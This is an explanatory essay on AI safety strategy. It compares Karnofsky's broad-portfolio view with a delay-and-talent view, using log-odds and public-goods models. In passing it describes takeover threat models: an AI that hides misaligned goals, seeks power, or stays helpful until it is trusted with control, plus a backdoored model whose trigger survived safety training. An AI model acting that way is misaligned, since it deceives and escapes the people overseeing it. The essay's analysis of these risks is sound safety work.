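# Buying time and recruiting exceptional researchers, or a broad portfolio of supporting work: two strategies for AI safety

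## The two views and where they come from

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. People in the field disagree about which work reduces the danger. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, contrasted two views. One is that almost nothing helps except delaying dangerous AI and finding unexpectedly brilliant researchers. The other, which he holds, is that many activities each make catastrophe less likely, and that several of them need people with strengths outside research, such as explaining things to the public or dealing with regulators.

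### Takeover, alignment and the deadline

People who hold either view worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own gain control and humans cannot win it back. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which takeover was the most common account of how AI could end in disaster. In the usual version, someone builds a highly capable system that acts on its own. Its goals differ somewhat from those of its operators, and it may hide the difference so that nobody modifies it. Because power is useful for almost any goal, the system tries to gain it. Seven of the 17 accepted this account to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about misuse, or about slower damage such as extreme inequality and the collapse of institutions.

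Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers shape a modern system's goals indirectly, by training it on an enormous amount of text and then rewarding it for answers that human judges approve of. A system can win approval by doing the task or by fooling the judge, and its good behaviour afterwards does not show which of the two it has learned. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggested that the best plan for an AI bent on takeover might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of most things anyway.

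An alignment method also has to exist before someone builds a system capable of takeover, because there would be no second attempt after a takeover. Nobody knows when such a system will be built, but there are reasons to fear that the field won't be ready. AI companies compete with one another, and Karnofsky thinks many people in the industry don't want to slow down. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his concerns left the industry. AI systems that can do AI research may also speed up progress. Among McLean's interviewees, David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking familiar to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

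### "Success without dignity"

Karnofsky drew his contrast in a 2023 essay, "Success without dignity". The title responds to "Death with Dignity" (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, treated survival as out of reach and urged people to fail with more dignity. Karnofsky asked what would happen in a "minimal-dignity" future, one in which humanity handles the problem badly. He assumed that the communities and research fields focused on catastrophic risk from misaligned AI would grow essentially no further in size or influence and would produce no highly surprising insights. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10%. That figure is a lower bound, and it does not account for other dangers from AI.

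The path he sketched has two stages. In the first, developers build AI that roughly matches human abilities without greatly exceeding them, and it turns out safe enough to work with. He thought this could happen without a breakthrough. A model that has absorbed a great deal of human writing may already have the ordinary concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a modest amount of reward may be enough to get the model to act on it. Some fairly simple precautions might help, such as training other AIs to argue that a given system is dangerous, trying hard to provoke bad behaviour before release, or training a model on its internal states as well as its answers.

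In the second stage, people use these systems to work on the harder problem of AI far beyond human level. Karnofsky reckoned in the 2025 interview that, because the systems run fast and in large numbers, they could do thousands or even millions of person-years of work in a few months. This work might produce a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, a demonstration of danger strong enough to persuade governments to act, or computer security good enough to contain very capable AI.

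Karnofsky listed the main objections himself. AI might pass human level before anyone can make use of human-level systems. It might be very hard to build human-level AI without it also developing ambitious, misaligned goals. And attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He gave each objection less than an even chance of being right, but any one of them could wreck the plan. If each had an even chance and the three were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in eight, or 12.5%. Karnofsky did not make this calculation, but it shows that "above 10%" is compatible with taking the pessimists seriously.

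Near the end, he described what he called a common state of mind, in which people think "We're screwed unless we get a miracle". They infer that practically nothing matters except buying time for the miracle, and attracting and supporting the unexpectedly brilliant people who might bring it about. This is the time-and-talent view. Buying time here means any action that delays the arrival of dangerous AI.

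Karnofsky's own view, the broad-portfolio view, starts from uncertainty. Humanity could be doomed even if its efforts go as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and it could be fine even if they go about as badly as possible. In cases between these extremes, each bit of alignment research, of standards and monitoring, or of security research helps somewhat. Karnofsky thought that many of these efforts would gain from things other than time and top intellects, namely people who worry about alignment and who also communicate well, have good contacts, know the current state of AI, and enjoy a good reputation with regulators and the public. Much of what such people do is supporting work, meaning safety work other than delay and alignment research, including standards, testing, security, communication and relations with regulators. Karnofsky also discussed a "playbook" of such measures with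 80,000 Hours, along with ways in which humanity might succeed by dumb luck.

He admitted that the longer list of ways to help also brings more ways for things to go wrong, some of them unpleasant to deal with, and that the trade-offs often have no clear answer. One of his examples was taking a job at an AI company, which may be the right choice but may still make the situation worse by speeding up AI.

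Karnofsky said in July 2025 that he still felt pretty good about the essay. 80,000 Hours summarised his estimate as roughly even odds of things going well if humanity remains reckless. His 2023 figure was for a different question, so the two can't be read as a fivefold rise, but he did say that he had become more hopeful. His reasons were mostly technical. For more than two years, AI had been capable enough to study but too weak to take over. Politics had disappointed him, because even moderate attempts at regulation had met with great hostility. By his account, then, the odds improved while work on regulation, an important kind of supporting work, was losing ground. This fits his belief in luck, but leaves open whether the effort changes the odds much.

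One reason the 2023 essay gave for some comfort has also weakened. Companies then used very little reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from reward, though the essay said this would probably change for the worse. By 2025 it had changed, and Karnofsky relied on the narrower point that the rewarded tasks were mostly short and well defined, so they gave a model little practice in gathering power. He expected the tasks to get longer. He also said that people who probed models for power-seeking had found only small signs of it, but that finding describes the systems of mid-2025 and can't be assumed to hold for later ones.

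### Who holds the first view

The time-and-talent view is Karnofsky's description of what other people think. The passage names none of them, and nobody has signed it as a statement of their own views. Karnofsky also said in 2025 that he had tried hard to understand the views of Yudkowsky's circle and had failed, which is a reason to compare his description with what the people closest to it have written.

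Yudkowsky shares the pessimism. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, someone asked how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate their work, and he first replied that he did not know. He saw no way out "through hard work alone", and thought that people could hope for a miracle and try to prepare for it. By a miracle he meant a favourable surprise that breaks his model of the situation, and its probability need not be negligible. Karnofsky's summary is therefore right to mention a miracle, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that only time and talent count. To him, preparing for an unknown miracle meant improving humanity's position on the course he expected, and "Death with Dignity" gives some credit even to research that yields only a warning that a company's managers ignore.

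Another essay, *What would we do if alignment were futile*, accepted his premises for the sake of argument and found two ways left to avoid catastrophe, one of them a massive increase in the pace of alignment work. The essay is narrow in the way Karnofsky described, but it does not argue for the premises.

Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later moved further from the description. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the objective as convincing major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. A book and a publicity campaign followed, which a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser described as unlike anything the organisation had tried before. MIRI thus still pursued delay, as the time-and-talent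 view recommends, but gave alignment research a smaller place. It seeks delay through persuasion and publicity, the sort of work that Karnofsky placed on the other side.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez reached a similar view from a different starting point. In 2022 they assumed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years, and that current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. They stressed both time and talent, because a delay gives the very best researchers longer to work. But they proposed to gain time by talking to staff at AI companies, developing tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, and writing papers that tie theoretical worries to real systems, which they said required strong communication, among other skills. They wanted about 40–60% of alignment researchers to do this kind of work,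 up from the roughly 20% they thought were already doing it, but they wanted people with a real chance of being among the best to stay in research.

The field seems to lean towards a mixture. McLean asked interviewees to imagine that the safety community had averted a catastrophe, and to say what would have averted it. They mostly named technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. Some thought the field had relied too much on theoretical argument and had neglected policy. These interviews are weak evidence about how many people hold the time-and-talent view, because nobody from MIRI or with similar opinions took part. McLean had invited some of MIRI's staff, but none was available.

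Hardly anyone in this group, then, holds the whole view, though several accept one of its two claims. The claims are independent, since a year of delay could be very valuable even if researchers differ little in ability, and a few researchers could matter enormously even if nobody can buy them more time.

### The suspicion about motives

Karnofsky added, with some reluctance, that he suspected the first view was self-serving for people who strongly dislike dealing with public relations and reputation and would rather concentrate on revolutionary intellectual work.

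Suspecting that someone holds a view because it is convenient is a reason to give their word less weight, but not a reason to think the view false. Suppose a person would believe that only research matters whether or not it is true, because the belief excuses them from work they hate. Their belief is then almost no evidence, and a listener should return to whatever they would have thought without hearing it. If the person has written out an argument, others can still judge it by its steps. The suspicion matters more where a view rests on judgement that outsiders cannot check. Much of this dispute rests on such judgement, especially the estimates of how hard alignment is.

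It also applies to Karnofsky, since the broad-portfolio view suits people who run institutions and get on well with companies. In 2025 he joined the AI developer Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky replied that people should not trust him in general, that it was reasonable to give a financial interest extra weight, and that ideology and personal history distort everyone's views to some extent. In 2023 he had written that he would enjoy work based on the first view at least as much as work based on his own, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check that either.

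Conduct is easier to check. If a dislike of public work explained the pessimists' views, we would expect them to avoid it, but MIRI took up a great deal of public work the year after Karnofsky's essay. This counts against the suspicion about the best-known pessimists, though it is weak evidence about the unnamed people Karnofsky may have had in mind.

Karnofsky also made an argument, which is stronger than his accusation. He found it strange to suppose that revolutionary inquiry is the "whole game" for almost any goal, especially when many of the people who think so also expect powerful AI soon. His doubt seems right as a starting assumption. His own examples of success, such as the eradication of smallpox, needed a lot besides ideas and looked messy up close. Yet some goals, such as proving a theorem, do depend on a single missing idea, and a good reputation with regulators doesn't help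 to find it. The two sides disagree about whether alignment is more like proving a theorem or eradicating smallpox. Supporters of the time-and-talent view can also partly answer the point about powerful AI coming soon, since they want to delay it because new ideas come slowly.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much depends on how contributions combine. A modest improvement in security or standards is worth having if the chance of success rises gradually, but it may add almost nothing if success requires passing a high threshold. The value of delay also matters. It depends on what researchers could do with another year, and on whether it makes a difference if that year comes now or just before the first dangerous system. Another year might be very valuable but impossible to get, so the attempts to buy time since 2022 are also relevant as evidence of whether delay is achievable.

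The case for talent holds only if researchers differ enormously in what they contribute, and if someone can find the exceptional ones, attract them and give them useful work before the deadline. The case for supporting work holds only if standards, testing and security lower the risk in practice, and if communication and good relations with regulators change what companies and governments do.

Even if each of these activities helps on its own, they may interfere with one another. People who campaign publicly for a shutdown could lose the goodwill of the companies whose systems they want to test, and a talented researcher who joins an AI company may bring the deadline closer. The remaining practical question is where one more researcher or dollar would add the most value, given what people are already doing.

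## When small contributions improve the odds

A slightly better safety test or slightly stricter security standard makes catastrophe slightly less likely. How much it raises the chance of success depends on how high that chance already was and on what else has to go right.

### The logistic success curve

If the chance of success is p, the odds of success are p divided by 1 − p. A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance to odds of 1 to 999. The log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so x is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Turning the formula round to get p from x gives the logistic function:

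p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Suppose that some piece of work doubles the odds. Doubling always adds about 0.69 to x, but its effect on p depends on where p starts. If the chance of success is 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 66.7%, a gain of nearly 17 percentage points. If the chance is 0.1%, the odds go from 1:999 to 2:999 and the chance rises to about 0.2%, a gain of about a tenth of a percentage point.

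The slope of the curve at any point is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. A very small improvement is therefore worth about 250 times as much in the middle as near the bottom. (For a full doubling the ratio is about 167, because the slope changes along the way.)

The curve is just as flat at the top, where doubling the odds raises the probability from 99.9% to only 99.95%. Someone almost sure that AI will turn out fine therefore has as much reason to think small efforts achieve little as someone almost sure of disaster. Small efforts look most valuable to people who think the outcome is open, as Karnofsky does.

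The curve is a simplification, since real efforts may not multiply the odds by a constant. Its main use is to keep people from assuming that hard work adds a few percentage points to any project's chance of success, however hopeless the project.

### Dignity and outs

Yudkowsky made that point in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, about a company that wants to build drones to buy and sell goods. The head of the company takes no interest in security. An investor hopes tactful advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%, and a security expert explains why it won't. If the odds against the project are a million to one, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still a 0.0% chance when rounded. The expert would give up on the project, but if it had a 15% chance, it would make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or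 even 80%.

Giving up on a project is good advice when the effort can go somewhere else. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity as a whole was in roughly the drone company's position, but humanity has no second project to move to. In "Death with Dignity" he proposed that people measure their work by the log-odds of survival. He argued that they lose heart if they measure it by the chance of survival, because a very small chance still rounds to 0% after it doubles. On the log-odds scale, doubling the odds adds the same amount however low they start. He called this measure dignity, and a project that doubles a very low chance of survival earns one bit of it.

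Quite modest work earns credit by this measure. His main example was interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. He expected the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, to produce at best a speculative warning that some system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what they could do about it, nobody would know, and the company would carry on because its rivals were close behind. He still preferred this to a world in which nobody had looked. A stronger warning might persuade two leading companies to stop. He expected that a third would then build the dangerous system perhaps a year later, but he gave credit for that outcome too.

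Yudkowsky also saw small gains as a way to prepare for a miracle. He thought helpful surprises were rarer than harmful ones, and he warned people not to bet on a particular one. Someone who assumes a scheme will work because otherwise everyone dies will probably reason the same way at the next obstacle. After a few such assumptions, they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one.

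*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, accepted his goal of raising the log-odds but objected to the mood. The phrase comes from card games, where an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A good player works out which cards those are and plays as if one of them will come, without pretending that it is likely. The essay presents this as Yudkowsky's strategy under a more encouraging name. Its examples of looking for outs include searching for alignment methods, searching for extremely talented researchers, and finding policies that give people more time. The time-and-talent view also recommends the last two. But the essay predicts that any workable plan will need several things to go right at once, and it considers working on one of them reasonable even when the others look unlikely.

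Critics in the discussion below the essay pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows the outs for AI. A person who plays to the few outs they can think of may spoil others without noticing. If one of the outs is that the next few years go less badly than expected, sensible all-round play is better than a gamble. Another critic imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way. These objections seem right to cautious readers and support work that would help in many situations, which also scores well on Yudkowsky's measure.

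### What pessimism changes

Suppose a research project doubles the odds of success and a security standard raises them by a fifth, so that each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the research adds 16.7 percentage points and the standard adds 4.5. If it starts at 0.1%, they add 0.1 and 0.02 points. Both gains are more than a hundred times smaller, but the research still adds more, because the probability of success always rises with the log-odds. The ratio between the gains rises from about 3.7 to 5, which could change the order in a close comparison once costs are included. Otherwise, pessimism is no reason to change the order or to drop supporting work that was worth doing before.

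When the odds are low, each doubling also adds more to the probability than the one before. Ten doublings turn odds of 1 to 999 into 1,024 to 999, a chance of slightly more than 50%. The first doubling adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds nearly 17. A pessimist therefore has good reason to contribute if they expect many others to do so, but much less reason if they expect to work alone. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits of dignity would add up to survival, but he expected only a handful of projects to earn a few bits each, and he expected more bad news. His forecast is about how much good work people will do and does not settle which kind they should do.

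Uncertainty about where humanity stands on the curve matters more than pessimism itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is so hard that the probability of success is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is easy enough for the probability to be 50%. Work that doubles the odds in either case adds about 1.8 percentage points on average, and 95% of that comes from the easier case. This can change how activities rank, because some help in only one of the two cases. Ordinary testing that doubles the odds only if alignment is fairly easy adds about 1.7 points on average. Deep theoretical work that multiplies the odds by ten, but only if alignment is very hard, adds about 0.8. Someone who is mostly pessimistic can therefore have good reason to do work that helps only if their pessimism is wrong. This differs from the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, because it doesn't require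 overstating the probability of the easier case.

Log-odds are a poor guide to choosing between gambles. A coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% on average, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the sure 0.5% and make survival less likely. It is safer to use log-odds to compare contributions to a single situation, and plain probabilities to choose between gambles.

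The time-and-talent view therefore also depends on the premise that success requires an insight nobody yet has, and that all other work is useless without it. The chance of success is then a × b, where a is the chance that someone finds the insight in time and b is the chance that things go well once they have it. If a is 1% and b is 50%, the chance of success is 0.5%. Doubling either number doubles that chance, but b can only double once, while a could in principle rise a hundredfold, which is a real argument for concentrating on time and talent.

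It doesn't make b irrelevant, though. To conclude that practically nothing else matters, one must also think that b is already close to 100%, or that nobody can do much to change it. Yudkowsky's story of the managers who ignore a warning suggests that b is low, because people who ignore a warning may also ignore a solution that takes time or money.

### Sums, links, shots and products

The formula a × b is one way contributions can combine, and economists have studied several. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) looked at public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets what everyone gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot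 rule, the largest contribution does, as when anyone's attempt might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize.

A fourth rule multiplies the contributions. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because this one kind malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In Kremer's model, a product passes through a series of tasks, and each worker's skill is the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. The value of the finished product depends on all the skills multiplied together. Extra workers can't make up for a lack of skill in any one task, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

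The rules give very different results for the same inputs. Suppose four parts of an effort have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Sum (out of 4) | Weakest link | Best shot | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.073 |
| Raise the weak part from 0.1 to 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.146 |
| Raise one strong part from 0.9 to 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.081 |

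Under the sum, an improvement helps equally wherever it is made. Under the weakest-link rule, only improving the weak part helps, and under the best-shot rule, only improving a strong part does. Under the product, every improvement helps, but the same step is worth nine times as much in the weak part as in a strong one.

If alignment research is the weak part, the product rule seems to support the time-and-talent view. Making the other three parts perfect would raise the result from 0.073 to only 0.1, while raising alignment to 0.9 would bring it to 0.656. But we can't tell from the rule which part is weak. If alignment were at 0.9 and security at 0.1, the same arithmetic would support hiring security engineers.

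In Kremer's model, better work on one task also adds more value when people do the other tasks well, which is why his firms put their most skilled workers together. A breakthrough that lifts alignment from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.58 to the product if the other three parts are each at 0.9, but only 0.1 if they are each at 0.5. Anyone who hopes for a breakthrough therefore has some reason to want competent institutions in place when it comes.

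Real cases can also fall between Hirshleifer's two rules. Cornes (2007) treats these rules as the extremes of a wider family that includes "weaker link" and "better shot" cases, in which the smallest or largest contribution has extra influence but does not determine the outcome alone.

### Which rule fits which problem

An alignment breakthrough looks most like a best shot. Once one group has found a method, others can copy it, and the failed attempts don't harm the successful one. Average quality hardly matters, so it makes sense to look for the best people and let many of them try. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 18% with ten attempts and 64% with fifty.

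Hirshleifer showed that communities fall furthest short of what they need under the best-shot rule, because everyone can wait for someone else to make the effort. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the theory's predictions, including that people free-ride most under this rule and least under the weakest-link rule. This finding supports the time-and-talent view, because it suggests that too few people will work on alignment unless someone recruits and pays them.

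Protecting a model from theft depends mostly on the weakest defence. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief needs only one way in, so excellent encryption doesn't make up for a careless employee. If several companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief's chance of getting one depends largely on the least secure company. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, modelled this kind of contest, in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. Security therefore benefits more from many conscientious people with the authority to enforce dull rules than from a lone genius.

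A reckless AI developer is also a weak link. If any one of several developers could cause a catastrophe, the caution of the rest doesn't remove the danger. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that all avoid it is 77%, and with twenty it is 36%. A voluntary pause has the same weakness, since it ends as soon as one capable developer stops observing it.

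Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke along the coast. When the sea rises above the lowest stretch, the whole island floods. Nobody gains by leaving the work to a neighbour, because the person who skimps gets flooded too. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, takes the simplest version of the game from a textbook. Two people can each pay 1, and each receives 2 if both have paid, so each gains by paying only if the other pays too. AI developers in this position would mainly need a way to check that their rivals were being careful.

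This only works if everyone wants protection. Brooks considers an islander who cares so little about floods that he builds nothing, which makes his neighbour's coastal dyke useless. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary is in the same position, and inspections won't help because they only reassure developers who are worried. That developer needs persuading or regulating, and both are supporting work.

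Brooks also noticed that the original story leaves out an option. A worried islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. This costs more, but it works whatever the neighbour does. The equivalent for AI would be defences that hold even when somebody else releases a dangerous system, such as very secure computer networks or trustworthy AI systems that help people catch untrustworthy ones. Whether such defences are possible depends on how much of an advantage attackers have over defenders, which was one of Karnofsky's worries about his plan.

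The last case is a company that could adopt an existing safety method. Somebody at the company has to know about the method, the managers have to accept its drawbacks, and the engineers have to apply it correctly. The chances of these steps multiply, so if each has an 80% chance, the company would use the method properly about half the time. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) discuss the second step in terms of a "safety tax", which is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. Their extreme example is a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but hardly any developer would accept the rule.

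So even a best-shot breakthrough may have to pass through several weaker steps before it protects anyone. Researchers can reduce the number of steps by finding a method so cheap and obviously effective that everyone adopts it. If the method is expensive or hard to verify, adoption depends heavily on people who know the managers and can explain why it is worth paying for.

### Layers and shared failures

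Under the product rule, every extra requirement lowers the chance of success, but extra safeguards raise it if each can prevent disaster alone. Four independent layers of protection that each stop half of all failures would together stop 93.75%. The qualities from the earlier example, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, gave 0.073 when every part had to work. As four independent backups, they would stop 99.91% of failures. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether safety activities must all work or can each prevent disaster alone.

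Engineers use several layers of protection, which they call defence in depth, in nuclear power and most other dangerous technologies. Dung and Mai contrast this with AI researchers' older search for a single dependable solution to alignment. They think defence in depth has become the more prominent idea, and they cite safety documents from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that include it. They prefer it because they doubt that one technique could ever be reliable enough when a failure would do so much harm. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases, while a single technique that fails 1% of the time would fail once in a hundred.

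That result depends almost entirely on the techniques failing independently. If all ten always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time and nine of them are useless. Even partial overlap makes the combination much less effective. In the earlier example of four layers that each fail half the time, if a common cause defeats all four at once in one case out of five and their remaining failures are independent, together they stop about 78% of failures instead of 93.75%, even though each layer is as good as before.

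Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures but also differ notably. For example, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could defeat several methods that had worked on weaker systems. Developers' unwillingness to accept a safety tax, meaning extra expense or worse performance in exchange for safety, could defeat any method that imposes one. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the trigger, even in combination.

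Dung and Mai make clear that their comparison of the seven techniques is theoretical. Nobody can yet measure how often the techniques would fail together in a system capable of takeover. There is also reason to expect more overlap in their failures than the list shows, because a misaligned AI, unlike a nuclear reactor, might look for the one route past all its safeguards.

Defence in depth therefore supports combining techniques that fail in different ways. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They deliberately left monitoring, safety evaluations and governance out of their comparison, and suggested that these could be promising layers because they work so differently. When a training method has failed, ten variations on it may not help, but good computer security still may.

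### Plans with more than one way to succeed

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay from 2026, applies the same reasoning to whole strategies. It examines the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which it considers the best from any leading AI company, and lists eight conditions that the plan relies on. For example, AI has to improve at a fairly predictable pace, Google's tests have to reveal dangerous abilities where they exist, and Google has to devote enough computing power to alignment research even when other uses would earn more. According to the essay, the plan fails if any one condition is false. If the conditions were independent and each was 90% likely to hold, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. At 80% each, the chance would be 17%.

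A breadth-first plan contains several actions that depend on different conditions. If one action needs only condition A, a second only B, and a third only C, the plan still works when any two of the conditions fail. The essay describes Google's plan as having a little of this breadth, because it tries to give models acceptable goals and also prepares to limit the harm if that fails. It argues for much more breadth, especially in the first few branches of a plan, where most of the probability lies.

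The list of eight conditions probably makes Google's plan look more fragile than it is. Conditions such as predictable progress and sufficient time to respond tend to hold or fail together, so we shouldn't simply multiply their probabilities. A condition that partly fails may also weaken a plan without ruining it. According to the essay, the joint probability of the conditions matters more than their number. A reader also wondered what a breadth-first plan could offer if an AI became vastly superhuman during a single short training run with no warning signs. Most of the branches would fail together in that case.

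Someone who considers many routes to a good outcome may still decide that most of the effort should go into one of them, including delay. The essay's top example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and how each might turn out well. Barnett and Scher conclude that the best strategy is to build the means to shut down dangerous AI development and then halt it. According to the essay, this is because the strategy relies on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

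In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside went further and argued that AI safety will never be solved once and for all, because there will always be more to do to make systems reliable. They drew on the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and no single part explains what the whole does. Accident investigators used to trace a disaster back through a chain of events to its root cause. Many industries now look instead for contributing factors, such as an organisation's safety culture, which may have no simple causal path to any particular accident but still make accidents in general more or less likely. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted people to treat AI in the same way.

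People could agree to call the problem solved when, say, the chance of AI killing a billion people within five years of its arrival falls below 10%. Reaching that threshold wouldn't have to depend on a single missing insight, since many combinations of better methods, more careful companies and stronger security might reduce the risk enough.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that a field should spread its bets, using AI safety's own past as an example. Safety researchers had put a large share of their effort into reinforcement learning while the rest of machine learning concentrated on other kinds of deep learning, and this left important systems neglected. By 2025 companies were relying heavily on reinforcement learning again, this time to train language models. The researchers who backed it early were therefore less wrong than they seemed in 2022, which somewhat strengthens the case for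 spreading bets. But the comparison with investing has limits, because investors diversify partly to reduce risk, even at the expense of a lower average return. Someone who only wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe has no such motive, and should spread effort only where extra work on the most promising approach has begun to achieve less, or where researchers would learn something useful from the bets. If alignment research helps only once it is complete, concentrating effort could be the better choice.

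It is also hard to learn which factors contribute most. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that nobody can run a trial, because nobody would be left to observe the result of an existential catastrophe. They propose borrowing factors that have proved useful in other dangerous industries. People in those industries learned much of what they know from accidents that left others alive to investigate, so the borrowed lessons will be most useful if AI systems cause smaller accidents before they can cause an existential catastrophe.

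## What an extra year is worth

An extra year before dangerous AI arrives helps only if people use it to make AI safer. Proponents of the time-and-talent view expect alignment researchers to do so. Several writers have tried to estimate how much that year would be worth, and whether one person can do more by delaying AI than by joining the research.

### The case for buying time

Larsen and colleagues argued in a 2022 essay that someone who does alignment research for a year adds one person's work, while someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year. An ordinary researcher who achieves such a delay also gives more time to the best researchers, who they thought were plausibly 50 to 100 times more valuable than the median.

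The essay also argued that an extra year is worth more shortly before very powerful AI arrives than it is earlier. Suppose a company is about to release a model that could improve itself into something far more powerful. A safety test reveals that the model is misaligned, so the company holds it back and warns its rivals. In the following months, more researchers than ever are working on alignment, and they understand the problem better. They know what kind of system they have to align and can use very capable AI to help. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of research with such assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year of research in 2022.

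One reader asked how extra time could come "later", since any delay just moves the date. The timing of a delay determines which AI systems exist during the extra time. If companies slow down now, for example by publishing fewer of their discoveries, the field still gets longer to grow and learn, but researchers spend that time studying weak systems. A pause near the end gives them longer with the systems that matter most. The essay therefore credited an early slowdown with most of the benefits of a late one, but not with better assistants or knowledge of the final design.

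In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues mentioned a rough calculation in which one hour of an alignment researcher's time, spent on delay, yielded 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They called several of its assumptions conservative, but they were still revising it and did not publish it with the essay, so readers could not check it.

### How long a delay has to be

The essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one of its authors, Akash (2022), posted it as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. A reader called Emrik turned its multiplication into a rule. An average researcher should work on delay if

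(delay caused) × (number of researchers) > (own remaining working time)

With five years left and 1,000 researchers, the break-even delay is five years divided by 1,000, or about 1.8 days. Anyone who could postpone dangerous AI by two days over a five-year career would add more research time that way than by doing research. The threshold is lower for a researcher who is less productive than average, because they give up less research.

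Another reader, Linch, thought the comparison was far worse for delay. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment and perhaps 30,000 on making AI more capable. One person trying to slow down 30,000 should have about a hundredth of the effect of one person joining 300. To justify working on delay, you would need to be about 100 times better at it than at research.

Emrik replied that the 30,000 cancel out because they make both kinds of work less likely to succeed. An average member of a field of 300 does about 0.3% of its work, so they would contribute as much by lengthening the remaining time by 0.3%. Linch answered that developers would not resist both kinds of work equally. If alignment came as a free software package, every major company would probably install it, but they would resist a request to stop building, and persuasion gets harder as more people have a stake in AI.

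The two calculations are compatible, because Emrik's rule gives the delay a person needs to cause and Linch's figures suggest how much an average person would cause. With 300 researchers and five years left, the break-even delay is about six days. If one person working on delay cancels the work of one average developer out of 30,000, they postpone dangerous AI by a 30,000th of five years, or about an hour and a half, which is a hundredth of the break-even delay.

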